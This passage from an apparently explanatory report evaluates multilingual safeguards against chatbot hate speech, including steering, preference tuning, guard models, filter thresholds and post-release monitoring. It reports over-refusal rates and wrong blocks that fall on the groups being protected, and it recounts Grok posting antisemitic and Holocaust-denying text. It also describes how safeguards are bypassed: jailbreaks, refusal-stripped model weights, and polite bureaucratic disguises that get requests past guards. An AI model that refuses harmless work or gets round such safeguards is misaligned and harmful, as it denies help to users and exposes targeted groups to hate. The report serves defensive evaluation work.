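Steering changes a model's activations while it is answering and requires no training. Li, Yong and Bach used English prompts to find 36 neurons (single units inside the model), out of mGPT's 196,608, that promote toxic words. Turning them down reduced the average toxicity score across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made harmless sentences obscene in several languages. However, mGPT is a small model from before the chatbot era, so these results are little help in predicting how a modern model would handle a request for hate speech.

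A team can also steer a model towards refusal by adding the English refusal direction. This worked only partly in Bashkir and Tajik, and adding more of it would probably make the model refuse more harmless questions too.

Editing permanently changes selected weights. Krasnodębska and colleagues mention a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) that adds a fixed "safety vector" to the weights of a fine-tuned model to restore its safeguards. This takes little compute because it needs only addition, but as with steering, a team has to check the effect in its own language. Steering and editing are better suited to quick repairs or experiments than to use as a product's only protection.

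### Over-refusal and lost fluency

Developers of recent open models have balanced refusing and helping differently. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the models below on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. The first column gives results for the original English requests, and the next two for translated requests and requests with local references. The jailbreak column is for the localised requests with a jailbreak added. All figures are percentages.

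| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Jailbreak | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 31.8 | 10.2 |
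| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 |

Switching to a better model may be easier than repairing a weak one. Qwen3.5 resisted nearly all these attacks and still answered most harmless requests, though it refused 17.0% of a second set of harmless requests. Olmo had no failures in English but failed on about one in seven translated requests. Averages over 60 languages can also hide a bad result in one of them.

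The two versions of Apertus, a Swiss model, show the usual trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The newer version complied with far fewer translated harmful requests but refused two and a half times as many harmless ones. It also remained weak against jailbreaks. The true over-refusal rates are probably lower than measured, because some of the supposedly harmless counterparts to the harmful requests looked harmful to the human checkers.

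Surprisingly, adding local references usually made requests for hate speech less successful, perhaps because a named extremist group is easier to recognise as dangerous than a vague description. This does not mean that models understand coded local insults, which would be hard to generate with a program.

Preference tuning can also teach a model when not to refuse. The training data can include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For a Tamil request to summarise a news report about caste violence, for example, the preferred answer is a good summary and the rejected one is a refusal. RefusEU has no such pairs, so a team that trains only on similar data risks producing a model that refuses whenever a prompt mentions a sensitive group.

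Loss of fluency is easier to overlook. In the study by Li, Yong and Bach, every model had a higher perplexity after training, and Aya-23 became clearly more repetitive. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the part of MPO that protects the model's English made answers slightly safer but lowered the average conversation score from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10, with the largest drops in Japanese and Bengali. A multiple-choice exam might miss this, so native speakers should compare the model's answers to ordinary questions before and after training.

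### How easily the training comes undone

Further training can undo a model's safety training. Dunca and colleagues cite several studies that found this. According to the title of one, by Qi and colleagues (2023), it can happen "even when users do not intend to". A company that adapts a safe open model to Tamil may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, even if the training texts are harmless. It makes sense to do the safety training after the language training and to repeat the hate speech test after any later change to the weights.

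Starting from a model without safety training is even riskier. Deng and colleagues found that Vicuna, an open chatbot without such training, gave unsafe answers to 57.17% of MultiJail's English prompts.

Removing safeguards on purpose takes little effort. Krasnodębska and colleagues simply downloaded versions of Llama 3.1 that other people had already altered to remove its refusals. In English, the attack success rate was 0.60% for Meta's 8B model and 74.71% for the altered one. Training the altered model on only 2,889 English examples brought the rate back down to 0.94%, but only someone who wants a safe model will do this. Once a team publishes its model's weights, no training method described here can stop others from removing the safeguards. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the weights on its own servers.

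### Choosing a method

The studies used different models, tests and definitions of success, so the effects in this table cannot rank the methods.

| Method | Training data | Measured effect | Access needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Defence | 500 examples, 10 languages | Unsafe answers: 10.19% to 3.95% | Fine-tuning service | Jailbreaks still worked 60% of the time |
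| English-only DPO (Li, Yong and Bach) | 24,576 pairs | Prompts with toxic text, Llama 3: 64.2% to 20.1% | Weights | Did not test harmful requests |
| Multilingual DPO (RefusEU) | 34,668 pairs, 12 languages | Attack success, altered 70B model: 67.93% to 0.47% | Weights | No harmless requests in the data |
| Global and local examples (Aya) | 5,457 safety and 30,000 general examples | Harmful answers, human count: 56.7% to 30.5% | Weights | Many harmful answers remained |
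| MPO | 700 pairs, 7 languages | Attack success, Llama 3.1: 31.91% to 5.98% | Weights | Copies gaps in the English safeguards |
| MULBERE | Translated jailbreaks and conversations, 6 languages | Attack success, Llama 2: 4.1% to 1.0% | Weights | Low starting rates, poor grader |
| Steering neurons | None | Toxicity score, mGPT: 0.175 to 0.032 | Weights and the software that runs them | Tested on one small, old model |

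A team can choose by working through these cases in order:

- **No access to the weights.** Use the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one, with examples in the style of Self-Defence. Otherwise put the money into instructions and filters.
- **The model writes the language badly.** Improve its general ability first or choose another model. Oppong and colleagues found so weak a link to English refusals in Twi, Hausa and Amharic that English data alone is a poor bet for such languages.
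- **The model writes the language well and refuses reliably in English.** Try MPO or ordinary preference tuning with a few hundred translated pairs, which native speakers have corrected. This is the cheapest option with good evidence behind it.
- **The remaining failures involve local groups or coded words.** Pay native speakers to write new examples, whatever the language's resources.

The team in Tamil Nadu would probably need both corrected translations and locally written examples. It could start with 100 corrected translations, then have local writers produce 200 hateful requests about its five groups and a similar but harmless request to match each one. Every request would have a better and a worse answer. At ten minutes per example, writing these 400 examples would take about 67 hours. None of the training examples should come from the team's 600 test cases.

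## Filters and instructions around the model

Teams that use a commercial model through the provider's service usually can't change its weights, but they can add safety instructions, translate requests into English before checking them, and run a guard model on requests and answers. Teams with open models also use these safeguards, because a filter is easier to replace than a model. These safeguards work only if the chatbot or a second program can recognise hate speech in the user's language.

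### Telling the model to check its answer

A short instruction can make a large difference when nobody is trying to get around it, as Piot and Parapar found with Llama 2 in English. Atil and colleagues tried a longer instruction on the six models and ten languages of their jailbreak tests. It tells the model to work in three steps:

1. Write a full answer to the request.
2. Review the answer against three rules and label it safe or unsafe. One rule forbids hate, harassment and discrimination. The others forbid instructions for wrongdoing and private or unsafe content.
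3. Return the answer if it is safe, or revise it if it is not.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to the 200 HarmBench requests, before and after adding the instruction. Atil and colleagues publish only relative changes, so the rates in the table were calculated from those. "Attack" means the method that surrounds a request with text meant to discourage refusal.

| Language | GPT-4o, attack | Llama-3.1-70B, attack | Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests |
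| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 15.0 / 0.5 | 47.5 / 84.5 | 11.5 / 27.5 |
| Spanish | 7.5 / 0.0 | 23.5 / 16.5 | 16.0 / 25.0 |
| German | 30.5 / 2.0 | 23.5 / 32.5 | 17.0 / 28.0 |
| Chinese | 32.5 / 3.0 | 77.0 / 45.5 | 12.0 / 16.5 |
| Arabic | 17.0 / 1.0 | 79.5 / 83.0 | 15.5 / 11.0 |
| Turkish | 5.0 / 0.5 | 92.0 / 89.5 | 26.5 / 23.0 |
| Korean | 18.5 / 2.0 | 87.0 / 87.5 | 20.0 / 11.0 |
| Bengali | 82.0 / 25.0 | 87.5 / 84.0 | 44.5 / 36.0 |
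| Swahili | 37.5 / 3.5 | 85.5 / 87.0 | 17.0 / 3.0 |
| Telugu | 38.5 / 3.0 | 81.5 / 82.0 | 47.5 / 36.0 |

The instruction protected GPT-4o well in every language except Bengali, where a quarter of the answers were still unsafe. It worked even better on Claude Sonnet 4. Under the same attack, that model's rate of unsafe answers had been as high as 47.5% (in Swahili), and the instruction cut it to 0.5% or less in all ten languages. But the instruction made Qwen2.5-7B less safe in English, Spanish, German and Chinese, even though the users in that test didn't try to jailbreak it.

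Atil and colleagues conclude that the instruction works better on stronger models, in which they include Llama-3.1-70B. That holds for plain requests, where this model improved in every language. Against the attack, however, the instruction barely helped the model in most languages and made it much worse in English. Perhaps telling the model to write a full answer first made it more likely to comply, and it then did not identify the answer as harmful.

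Some of the published percentages make small changes look large. For German requests in formal logic, Claude Sonnet 4's change of −200% means that its unsafe answers rose from five to 15 out of 200. A larger problem is that the experiment used only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless ones the instruction would make a model refuse. A team can measure this by sending its 200 harmless twins with and without the instruction. The team also has to hide the model's first draft from users, since it may contain hate speech that the final answer leaves out.

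### Can the model recognise hate speech?

Self-checking relies on the model to tell hateful text from harmless text. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this ability with 500 hateful and 500 harmless social media posts in each of five categories: English, English mixed with an Ethiopian language, Amharic, Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo. They gave each model an English definition of hate speech and six labelled examples in the language of the posts, then asked it to label each post as hate or not.

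The table shows the percentage of hateful posts that two of the models found and the percentage of harmless posts they flagged. The second percentage was calculated from the published precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

| Posts | GPT-4o, hateful found | GPT-4o, harmless flagged | Mistral-7B, hateful found | Mistral-7B, harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 86.4 | 10.8 | 99.6 | 64.6 |
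| Mixed English | 14.8 | 7.6 | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Amharic | 21.4 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Tigrigna | 31.8 | 37.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Afaan Oromo | 8.0 | 6.8 | 89.6 | 91.0 |

GPT-4o found most of the hateful posts in English but few of those in other languages. For Afaan Oromo, the paper prints 8.0%, which is probably a slip because its other figures fit 44 posts out of 500, or 8.8%. The conclusion is the same either way. In Tigrigna, GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the harmless posts than of the hateful ones. When posts mixed English with a local language, it missed most of the hate, which is worrying because many people write that way.

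Mistral seems to do better until one looks at the harmless posts. It found all the hateful Amharic posts by flagging 986 of the 1,000 posts. Its F1, a common score for classifiers, was nevertheless the highest in Amharic. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of hateful posts found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral has the best F1 in Amharic, 67.3%, with a precision of 50.7% and a recall of 100%. Labeling every post in this balanced set hateful would give a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, so Mistral is barely better than no detection at all. Its scores in Tigrigna (65.7%) and Afaan Oromo (63.9%) are below that baseline. A team comparing filters should always ask what share of harmless text each one flags.

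The paper has identical rows for different models in several places, so its ranking of the other models is unreliable. The posts were comments on videos, so some may also be hard to judge without the video. But GPT-4o handled the English posts well, and they came from the same kind of source.

### Checking an English translation

If a program recognises hate speech much better in English, translating requests into English before checking them seems sensible. For example, a product can translate a Tamil request and run an English filter on the translation. If the filter finds nothing, the chatbot answers the original request. The product can check the answer the same way before the user sees it.

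Translation can remove what the filter needs to detect hate speech. The fruit name used as an insult in South-East Asia is translated as an ordinary fruit. Irony may come out as praise, and the software may not recognise Tamil in Latin letters as Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most standard translation models either clean up toxic text, because of their safety filters, or mistranslate local slang. The paper covers translation from Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but the same problems probably occur in the other direction.

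Automatic checks may not reveal meaning lost in translation. Chua and colleagues used a program that scores similarity of meaning to compare the Singlish originals with translations that language experts had approved. The Malay translations scored 72.9 out of 100 and the Tamil ones only 30.8. A low score in Tamil is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the translation, and native speakers have to compare a sample of translations with the originals.

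There is little direct evidence on whether translating a text first improves hate speech detection. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of asking four open models whether a text was hateful, in Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Italian, Turkish, Hindi and Arabic. One prompt had the model translate the text before judging it. Among the prompts without examples, it did best in only three of 59 combinations of model, language and test type, and never on HATECHECK's functional tests.

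All eight languages have a lot of digital text, so the models may have gained little from switching to English. But Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dey and colleagues in which translation helped in three South Asian languages with fewer resources. Translating first is therefore worth testing in Amharic, if the translation software is good enough.

Translation errors compound filter errors. Suppose translation preserves the hate in 70% of hateful Tamil requests, and an English filter catches 90% of those. Together they catch 63%. A filter that reads Tamil directly and catches 65% would do slightly better without needing translation. Checking both versions and blocking a request if either looks hateful would catch more hate, but it would also block more harmless requests.

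### Guard models in many languages

As well as labelling a text safe or unsafe, many guard models name the category of harm. The main multilingual ones that researchers were still testing in 2026 are:

- **Llama Guard 4**, from Meta, which accepts text and images. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), its training data included multilingual examples, some written by experts and others translated.
- **PolyGuard**, which covers 17 languages. It learned from machine translations of an English safety dataset, so it may have inherited the translation problems described above.
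- **Qwen3Guard**, from Alibaba, which comes in three sizes. It has a separate label for controversial text, which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode lets through.
- **gpt-oss-safeguard**, from OpenAI, which applies a policy that the operator writes. A team can therefore name its own protected groups.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested all four guards, along with the older Llama Guard 3. The first two columns of the table give F1 on PolyGuard's own multilingual test. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests each guard detected after a language model had disguised them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries in one of 13 languages or regional varieties.

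| Guard model | Requests, F1 | Answers, F1 | Disguised requests found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73 | 63 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66 | 49 | 16 |
| PolyGuard | 89 | 57 | 21 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85 | 71 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 86 | 75 | 72 |

Newer versions of a filter are not always better. Llama Guard 4 scored below its predecessor on both requests and answers, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) also found a lower score on answers (53.4, compared with 65.8). The drop was small in English (69.7 to 66.4) but large in Arabic (62.6 to 46.8).

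PolyGuard was the best on requests, but it had an advantage because its training data and this test come from the same English source, translated in the same way. It and Qwen3Guard are also close on requests in other tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports 86.0 for PolyGuard, 86.6 for Qwen3Guard's strict mode and 82.6 for its loose mode. *PGuard* (2026) ranks PolyGuard first on requests, at 86.9, and YuFeng-XGuard first on answers, at 79.3.

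The guards' scores on answers vary much more between studies. PolyGuard has an F1 of 57 in the table, 74.0 in *OpenGuardrails* and 76.2 in *YuFeng-XGuard*, apparently on the same test. The three evaluations may have used different versions or settings. A difference of a few points between two guards in one study is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Nearly all these studies also promote a new guard of their own.

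Developers can also present their results favourably. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages its models' scores using whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose one mode before seeing the requests, so the operator's results would probably be somewhat lower.

The last column needs particular caution because Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that each request might break, while the other guards relied on their built-in categories. The rules came from 17 laws and policy documents on AI, and some cover matters that general guard models were never meant to detect. The test is also not specific to hate speech. But it does show that polite, official-sounding wording gets harmful requests past guards that do well on ordinary tests, much as the classifier in Piot and Parapar's study missed politely worded hate.

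Neither Tamil nor Amharic is among *BabelSafe*'s languages. *CREST* (2025) gives some hope for languages that no guard officially covers. The smaller version of this guard model did about as well in low-resource languages absent from its training data as in the languages it was trained on. This is the developers' own finding, so a team should repeat the test with hate speech from its own country.

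### A local filter for Singapore

Singapore is the best-documented example of a government building its own filter. GovTech, its government technology agency, helped create the filter LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, a test set of 1,341 texts in each of Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Singlish texts include forum comments, comments rewritten as requests, and examples that language models generated to fool existing filters. Three language models labelled the Singlish texts by majority vote, with an average agreement with human labels of 0.70 (kappa), and GPT-4o mini translated the texts into the other languages.

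*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small classifier. A commercial OpenAI model turns each text into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and a network with only 850,000 parameters uses these numbers to score six categories of harm and label the text safe or unsafe. Retraining the network takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so the team can respond quickly to new slang. However, every text goes to OpenAI, and the network may need retraining if OpenAI changes its model.

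The table gives F1 on RabakBench for all its categories of harm. LionGuard 2's scores come from Tan and colleagues, and the others from Chua and colleagues.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
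| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

LionGuard 2's scores for Chinese and Malay are swapped between two tables in its paper. The order used here is more likely to be correct because it makes the paper's scores for other filters match those of Chua and colleagues.

LionGuard 2 performed best in Singlish and Chinese, but Qwen3Guard did better in Malay and far better in Tamil. Tan and colleagues, who developed LionGuard 2, say it also led in Malay, but they had not compared it with Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. WildGuard, an older guard, did well in Singlish but found almost nothing in Tamil, which shows that testing a filter in only one language can be misleading.

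Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 86.7% (last row), higher than any real filter's score except LionGuard 2's in two languages. Qwen3Guard's high scores may partly reflect how much it flags, because Chua and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Filters also flagged harmless Singlish. Most treated a common exaggeration about jumping onto a railway track, used to express frustration, as a sign of self-harm.

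A filter's results on hate speech alone can differ from its results on harmful content in general. On the Tamil part of SGHateCheck, the functional test by Ng and colleagues, Tan and colleagues report F1 scores of 75.3 for Microsoft's Azure filter, 72.1 for Llama Guard 3, 64.5 for LionGuard 2 and 58.8 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on this test, although it did much better on the Tamil part of RabakBench, which covers a wider range of harms.

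A team that uses someone else's filter also adopts its makers' definition of hate. The labelling instructions for RabakBench, for example, do not treat sexuality as a protected characteristic, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult rather than hate. The filter may still block it, but a team that acts only on the "hateful" label would miss it.

### Building a classifier from local text

LionGuard 2's most useful lesson for other teams is how much a filter's performance depends on its training data. Its average F1 was 80.3% with local comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both. A version trained only on Singlish had an F1 of 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, but this fell to 23.1 when Tan and colleagues added machine translations in Malay and Tamil. They suspect that the translations had lost their toxicity or context. More data in the right language can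 therefore make a filter worse if the data are poor.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues compared two small trained classifiers with the best prompts for general language models, which gives a rough idea of how many labelled examples a team needs. With real posts, the classifiers matched the prompts after 100 to 200 examples in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. With all the Spanish training data, the better classifier scored 82.8, compared with 68.9 for the best prompt. This score averages the F1 for hateful and harmless posts, so flagging every post would not score highly.

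The trained classifiers did much worse on HATECHECK's functional tests. In Hindi they scored no more than 24.9, while the best prompt scored 66.6. They had probably learned the words and topics of their own dataset rather than the difference between hate and condemnation of hate. A team that trains its own filter should include harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones in the training data, and test the filter on other sentences of this kind.

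Atil and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise unsafe answers, using only Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests as training data. The best classifiers had an F1 of 87% to 89% on answers to jailbreaks, including answers from other models. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best F1 was 68%. That classifier caught 89% of the undesirable answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were undesirable.

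Atil and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not carry over well to other models' plain answers. This may be true, but the proportion of unsafe answers must also have affected the result. About 15% of the answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 64% for one of the attacks, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when fewer answers are unsafe. The best and worst languages changed with the design of the classifier. Against the attack that discourages refusals, the classifiers did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in languages with more resources. The user's request was the only extra information that reliably helped, so it makes sense to give an answer filter the request along with the answer.

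### One million requests

False alarms matter far more in a real product than in any of these tests, because most users never ask for hate speech. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 seek hate speech. If its filter catches 60% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests, it stops 600 requests for hate speech and 19,980 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
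| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeking hate speech | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,580 | 979,420 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2.9% of the blocked requests sought hate speech. The filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly, but a program that never blocked anything would classify about 99.9% correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless requests, the same filter would have a precision of nearly 97%. Precision on a test set therefore doesn't predict precision in a product. To estimate that, the team needs the share of hateful requests the filter blocks, the share of harmless requests it blocks, and an estimate of how often users ask for hate speech.

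Most filters give each text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which to block it. Raising the threshold avoids wrong blocks but lets more hate through, as in this continuation of the example:

| Threshold | Hate requests blocked | Hate requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 800 | 200 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
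| Medium | 600 | 400 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| High | 400 | 600 | 999 | 28.6% |

The choice depends on how much harm a missed request does. The model's safety training still applies to requests the filter misses, and the model would also have refused many of those the filter blocks. If the model refuses 80% of requests for hate speech whether or not the filter catches them, the medium threshold reduces the number of hateful answers by 120, from 200 to 80, but causes 19,980 wrong blocks. A team whose model already refuses most such requests might therefore prefer the high threshold.

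Each filter also needs its own threshold. According to Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, University of Pennsylvania researchers compared seven AI moderation systems in 2025. Mistral's system gave many examples a score close to 1, while OpenAI's scores tended to be much lower, sometimes less than half those of other systems. Scores also depended on which group was attacked. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore be strict with one system and lenient with another, and could protect some groups better than others.

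People can't review every block, since the 20,580 blocked requests would take 343 hours at one minute each. Human review is more practical at the high threshold, where 1,399 blocks would take about 23 hours, or for a random sample. Human review is also too slow for a user who is waiting for an answer. For uncertain scores, the product could instead pass the request to the chatbot with a stricter instruction and check the answer, so that a student asking about a massacre would still get help.

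The average rate of wrong blocks doesn't show which users are affected most. Suppose that 50,000 of the harmless requests mention caste and the filter blocks 20% of these. Those 10,000 wrong blocks would be half of the total, although requests mentioning caste are only 5% of the harmless ones. Many would come from Dalits describing discrimination, or from students and journalists writing about it. The chatbot would be least useful to the people the filter is supposed to protect. A team should measure wrong blocks separately for requests that mention each group, and for each script and mixture of languages.

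### Combining filters

Adding a second filter can catch some of what the first one misses. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the team adds another filter that also catches 60% of hate requests and wrongly blocks 2% of other requests. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, the second misses 40% of the 400 hate requests that got past the first, which leaves 160. The product then stops 840 of the 1,000 hate requests instead of 600. The number of wrongly blocked requests nearly doubles, from 19,980 to about 39,560, because each filter adds its own mistakes.

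If both filters were trained on translated English data, they are likely to miss the same Tamil insults. Suppose the second filter misses 350 of the 400 hate requests that the first one missed. It then stops only 50 more, although it catches 60% of hate requests when tested alone. The number of harmless requests blocked could still rise almost as much as before if the two filters misjudge different ones.

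Llama Guard 3 caught 3% of the disguised requests in *BabelSafe*, Llama Guard 4 caught 16%, PolyGuard 21% and Qwen3Guard 4%. All four together would have caught at most 44%, and only if no two guards caught the same request. Zhao, Chen and colleagues do not report how many requests were caught by more than one guard, so the combined figure could be as low as 21%. The four guards, which have similar built-in categories, would therefore have missed more than half of these requests while using four times as much computation as one guard.

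The operator can also require both filters to agree before blocking. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, this would reduce the wrong blocks to about 400 but stop only 360 hate requests. This rule may suit a library or a news archive, where people often have good reasons to quote hateful text.

Combining filters helps more when they work in different ways. One could check the original text and another its English translation. A classifier trained on local data could catch slang that a general guard misses, while the general guard covers rare topics missing from the local data. Checking answers as well as requests helps less if the same guard checks both and doesn't recognise the insult.

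The team in Tamil Nadu can measure the gain from adding a second filter before paying for it. The team can collect hateful Tamil answers, in both scripts and mixed with English, and run each candidate filter on them. For every pair of filters, it then counts the hateful answers that both miss and the harmless counterparts that either would block. Qwen3Guard is a reasonable first candidate because of its RabakBench score in Tamil. The best filter to pair with it is the one that catches the most hate that Qwen3Guard misses, which may not be the one with the second-highest score.

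## Keeping the safeguards working after release

A chatbot that passed every test before release can start writing hate speech months later. The operator may change its instructions, the provider may replace the model, or users may start using a new insult that the filter doesn't detect. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted hateful or Holocaust-denying text on the social network X several times in 2025. xAI blamed two of these failures on changes to the software around the model.

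### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its posts and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said the problem was independent of the language model. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. For 16 hours, posts on X could sway Grok's answers even when they contained extremist views. xAI then temporarily switched off the bot, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

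This may not be the whole explanation. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it gathers probably played a part too. Because the two changes to the instructions were so close together, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The problem also lay partly in the model, which was evidently capable of writing such posts once its instructions changed.

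xAI had already promised tighter controls two months earlier. After an update on 14 May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, which the company attributed to an "unauthorized modification", and it said that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks which checks xAI then introduced, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. A team should be able to answer both questions about its own product.

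### Retesting after every change

The team in Tamil Nadu should retest its chatbot whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the filter, the sources the chatbot searches or anything else that affects the answers. After a small edit to the system prompt, 100 of the 600 cases might be enough, spread over the groups, tasks and scripts. The team should run all 600 after switching to a new model or training the current one further, since further training can weaken refusals. Some providers update a commercial model without changing its name, so the team can ask for a fixed version if the provider offers one, or run the 100-case test every week.

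A fixed limit can hide a decline. Suppose that 4 of the 200 requests that seek hate speech succeed before an update and 12 succeed after it. Both versions pass the team's limit of 20. But the requests are the same, so the team can compare them one by one:

| | Hateful after | Not hateful after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful before | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not hateful before | 10 | 186 | 196 |
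| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The answers to twelve requests changed, and ten got worse. If the update had made no overall difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The team should read those ten answers before releasing the update, and keep the previous model, instructions and filter so that it can restore them quickly.

### Sampling conversations by language

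A test covers only what its writers thought of, so native speakers should also read some real conversations. A simple random sample would mostly contain conversations written in the most common way, so the team should sample each way of writing separately. In the following invented example, users hold 100,000 conversations with the Tamil chatbot in a month, and the team reads 300 for each way of writing.

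| How the user writes | Conversations | Read | With a hateful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil letters | 90,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| Latin letters | 8,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Tamil mixed with English | 2,000 | 300 | 12 (4%) |

A random sample of 900 would have included only about 18 mixed conversations, with a 48% chance that none of them contained a hateful answer. The team would then have missed the chatbot's weakest point. But it cannot simply add up the last column, because 21 out of 900 (2.3%) gives the rare kinds too much weight. Weighting each rate by its share of all conversations gives 1.14%:

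0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 4% = 1.14%

At two minutes per conversation, the reading takes 30 hours a month. The language-detection software will mislabel some romanised Tamil, so the team should also read a few conversations it could not classify.

Even a random sample of 900 conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000. To find rare failures, reviewers can also read conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold, but they should leave these out of the monthly failure rate because they were not chosen at random.

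People tell chatbots about their religion, caste and health, so reading samples of their conversations intrudes on their privacy. The operator should tell users about this reading in their own language, remove names before anyone sees the samples, and delete the samples on a fixed date.

### ADL's test in Persian and English

Outside organisations can also find problems that the operator has missed. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group founded to protect Jewish people, compared four chatbots in Persian and English. It used ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks, but designed them around a user who had already encountered conspiracy theories.

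ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. ADL reports putting eight prompts to each model ten times in each of two languages, and getting 800 answers. Eight prompts would give only 640 answers (8 × 10 × 4 × 2). Ten would give 800, and one table includes an answer to a "Prompt 10". Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English. GPT-4.1 then summarised the main points as a starting guide, and ADL's researchers read the answers themselves.

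In the tests, all four models rejected antisemitic claims less clearly in Persian than in English. One question used a Persian adjective that treats Jewishness as an insult. Gemini's English answers always identified the term as antisemitic, but its Persian answers rarely did and mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Jews controlled President Trump, Grok said in English that there was no credible evidence, but one of its Persian answers denied this only "in the strictest sense". However, two of the three Persian answers printed from Grok do mention antisemitic undertones or old stereotypes about Jews.

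Some of the differences had little to do with hate. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and several Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. ADL does not know why, but the chatbots may have searched the web less often for questions in Persian.

ADL asked each question ten times, so a few odd answers are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the report gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how large the gap is or which model did worst. It also does not state whether the researchers who compared the answers knew which language each was originally in. A native speaker checked only 20 random translations and some of the quoted passages. ADL acknowledges that using Gemini to translate Gemini's own answers is a possible conflict of interest.

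The test also measured something other than hate speech. Most of the quoted Persian answers are evasive rather than hateful, and annotators using the labels "hateful", "safe" and "unintelligible" would probably call them safe. Some of the questions concern governments, and people disagree about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic. ADL has a position in that debate and applied what it calls a Western framework, though Persian speakers reviewed its prompts and findings. A tester with less of a stake in the debate might have judged some answers differently, but the printed answers about the Persian adjective are hard to dismiss.

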